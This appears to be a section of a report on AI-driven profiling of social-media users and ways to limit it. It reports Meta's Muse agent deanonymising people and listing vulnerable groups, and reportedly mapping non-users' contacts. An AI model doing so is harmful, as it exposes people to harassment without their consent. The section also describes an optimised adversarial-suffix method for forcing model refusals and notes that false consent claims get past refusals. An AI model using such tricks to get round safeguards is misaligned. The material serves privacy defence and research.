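Yan and colleagues also tried adding a short string of text to the end of a post to make a language model refuse to profile its author. The software starts with a phrase written by hand, replaces a few pieces of it at random, and keeps the version that makes a refusal most likely. It scores each candidate *s* by the first two words of the model's reply:

*J*(*s*) = log *p*(first word is "I") + *β* log *p*(second word begins a refusal)

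The software first searches for a string that reliably produces "I", then for one that also produces a refusal. The second words it looks for are "cannot" and "apologize", and *β* sets how much they count.

On four models that anyone can download, these strings cut accuracy from 50–57% to below 7% without changing the rest of the post. Combining them with TRACE cut it to below 3%. An attacker could still guess at random whenever the model refused, which would raise the success rate to about 13–14%. Another open model, Qwen 2.5, tended to refuse and then answer anyway, so the researchers used strings that pushed it towards a wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 10.3%.

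This defence is less useful than it looks from the numbers. The search needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words, so the researchers could not use it against GPT-4o or Gemini. An attacker could probably delete the odd-looking string before profiling the post. The defence also wouldn't work on a classifier like Huang and Carley's, because it relies on the model refusing and a classifier cannot refuse.

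### Limits on collection and search

Platforms can make mass profiling harder by requiring a login, limiting how many posts each user can load, charging for bulk access and not offering a way to search everyone's posts. If each account could load 1,000 posts a day and a profiler needed 50 posts per person, one account could cover 20 people a day. Profiling the 5.4 million users in Huang and Carley's pandemic study would then take about 740 years with one account, or about nine months with 1,000 fake accounts. The same limit would still let someone read one person's posts in minutes.

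These limits can block mass profiling unless the profiler has money or is willing to break the rules, but they hardly affect a stalker with one target. It is hard to measure how much profiling they prevent, because people who profile others covertly don't report when they give up.

The harm to independent research is much clearer. For example, Twitter's restrictions in 2023 ended Sharma and colleagues' public service. In a survey that year by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, researchers reported cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies of X because of limits on access. Honest researchers lose the most because they follow such rules. Giving free access to researchers approved by an independent body, while banning them from naming individuals, would reduce the harm.

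### Meta's Muse

A platform that limits automated searches of its posts can undo that protection by giving an AI agent access to its data. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026. Other companies' assistants can't search Facebook and Instagram the way Muse can, because Meta offers the public no general tool for searching posts with software.

On 1 October, Antipov described a two-day test of Muse by Hunterbrook, a news outlet whose affiliated investment fund can trade on its reporting. The journalists asked Muse to find people in particular groups, some of them occupational, such as election workers, immigration agents, serving US sailors and transgender teachers. Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts for each request. It used posts, comments, profile descriptions, videos and current and former usernames, and sometimes added a full name or employer from a web search.

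Muse also linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner, and matched a private Instagram profile to a real person through its username and information elsewhere on the web. It also named someone whose identity news reports had withheld for fear of harassment. This goes well beyond profiling people from their posts alone, but it puts role labelling and deanonymisation into a consumer product that requires no technical skill. Some of the labels may well be wrong, because election workers are rare and a list of 100 could include many people who only post about elections.

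A few days later, Booth (2026) reported in *Time* (*Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*) that Muse's internal instructions direct it to map its users' contacts, including people who don't use Muse, and to share anonymised insights across the system.

Meta said when it launched Muse that it had designed the agent for safety and privacy. Each user's copy runs in a separate virtual machine, and a second agent, Sentinel, monitors its internet access and must ask for permission before sensitive actions. Meta strengthened its safety warnings after an outside researcher found a flaw in September that might have exposed one user's emails and files to another. These measures mainly protect Muse's users and do little for other people whose posts Muse collects.

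Montana's attorney general announced on 23 November that he was leading a multi-state investigation into Meta's AI agent, Muse, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). He has demanded documents on how Meta uses Muse users' data and on any profile it creates "for every person in the user's life". He is also looking into reports that Muse showed some users other people's bank balances. Meta has 30 days to respond, until around 23 December. The investigation may not settle whether Muse should be able to list strangers by occupation, since it focuses on users' data and the people they know.

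### AI companies' rules and refusals

Meta's terms forbid using its AI services for surveillance or to violate others' privacy. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules against some kinds of surveillance and privacy violations. A company can close an abuser's account under such rules, but only after someone notices the abuse.

A model can also refuse a request to profile someone. In the Hunterbrook test, Muse refused some requests because of the risk of profiling or harassment but fulfilled other, very similar ones. The best models in Desai and colleagues' study almost never refused to name a text's author. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because guessing someone's job from a few posts looks like a harmless reading exercise, unlike a request for bomb-making instructions.

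Stricter refusals would also block some legitimate requests. A journalist looking for local reporters and a stalker looking for one of them could send the same request. A model usually can't check who is asking, and someone can easily give it a false reassurance, as the Zurich researchers did by stating that Reddit users had consented. Companies could refuse requests for a name or a list of people in a vulnerable group more often, and requests for totals less often, which would leave most research unaffected.

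Testing before release could catch the worst failures. Two days of ordinary requests were enough to reveal Muse's behaviour, so Meta could have found it with a similar test before launch. Companies can also watch for customers who profile thousands of people. Neither safeguard works for models that people download and run on their own computers, where the developer can't see requests or close accounts.

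### Publishing research without exposing the accounts

The simplest way for researchers to avoid giving others a ready-made list of labeled accounts is to publish only group figures, such as the share of false stories that reporters spread, and keep each account's label private. Group figures can still expose someone if the group is small. If a table lists one news reporter in Slack Water's town, anyone who knows the account can guess who the reporter is.

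Merging small groups keeps published counts from exposing individuals, and so does adding random noise to each count. In a common method called differential privacy, the noise has a typical size of 1/*ε*, where *ε* is a number the researcher chooses. Adding or removing one person then changes the probability of any published count by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. With *ε* = 0.5, the count is off by two accounts on average. That makes no practical difference to a total of 64,000 reporters, but it hides whether a town has one reporter or none.

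Other researchers can't check the labels if a study publishes only totals. One compromise is to publish the identifiers of posts without their text or labels, as *What Parents Can See* planned to do. Anyone repeating the study then has to download the posts again, and won't get any that users have since deleted. This respects deletion, but it works badly on platforms that charge heavily for data. Another option is to let approved researchers see the labels under an agreement not to publish or share them. Replacing account names with codes is not enough if the file includes the posts, because searching for a distinctive sentence can reveal the account.

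Releasing a trained classifier can undo much of the benefit of these precautions, since anyone can use it to recreate the labels. Withholding the classifier gives only limited protection, because others can train a new one on a few thousand labelled accounts or prompt a language model instead. But withholding it does prevent the researchers' own work from becoming the easiest way to find the people they studied.

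Researchers can also let people ask them to remove their accounts from a dataset. Few people know that they are in one, so this is of little use unless researchers notify them or provide a page where they can check. Researchers also have to make the offer before they publish the dataset, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards, as EU DisinfoLab discovered.
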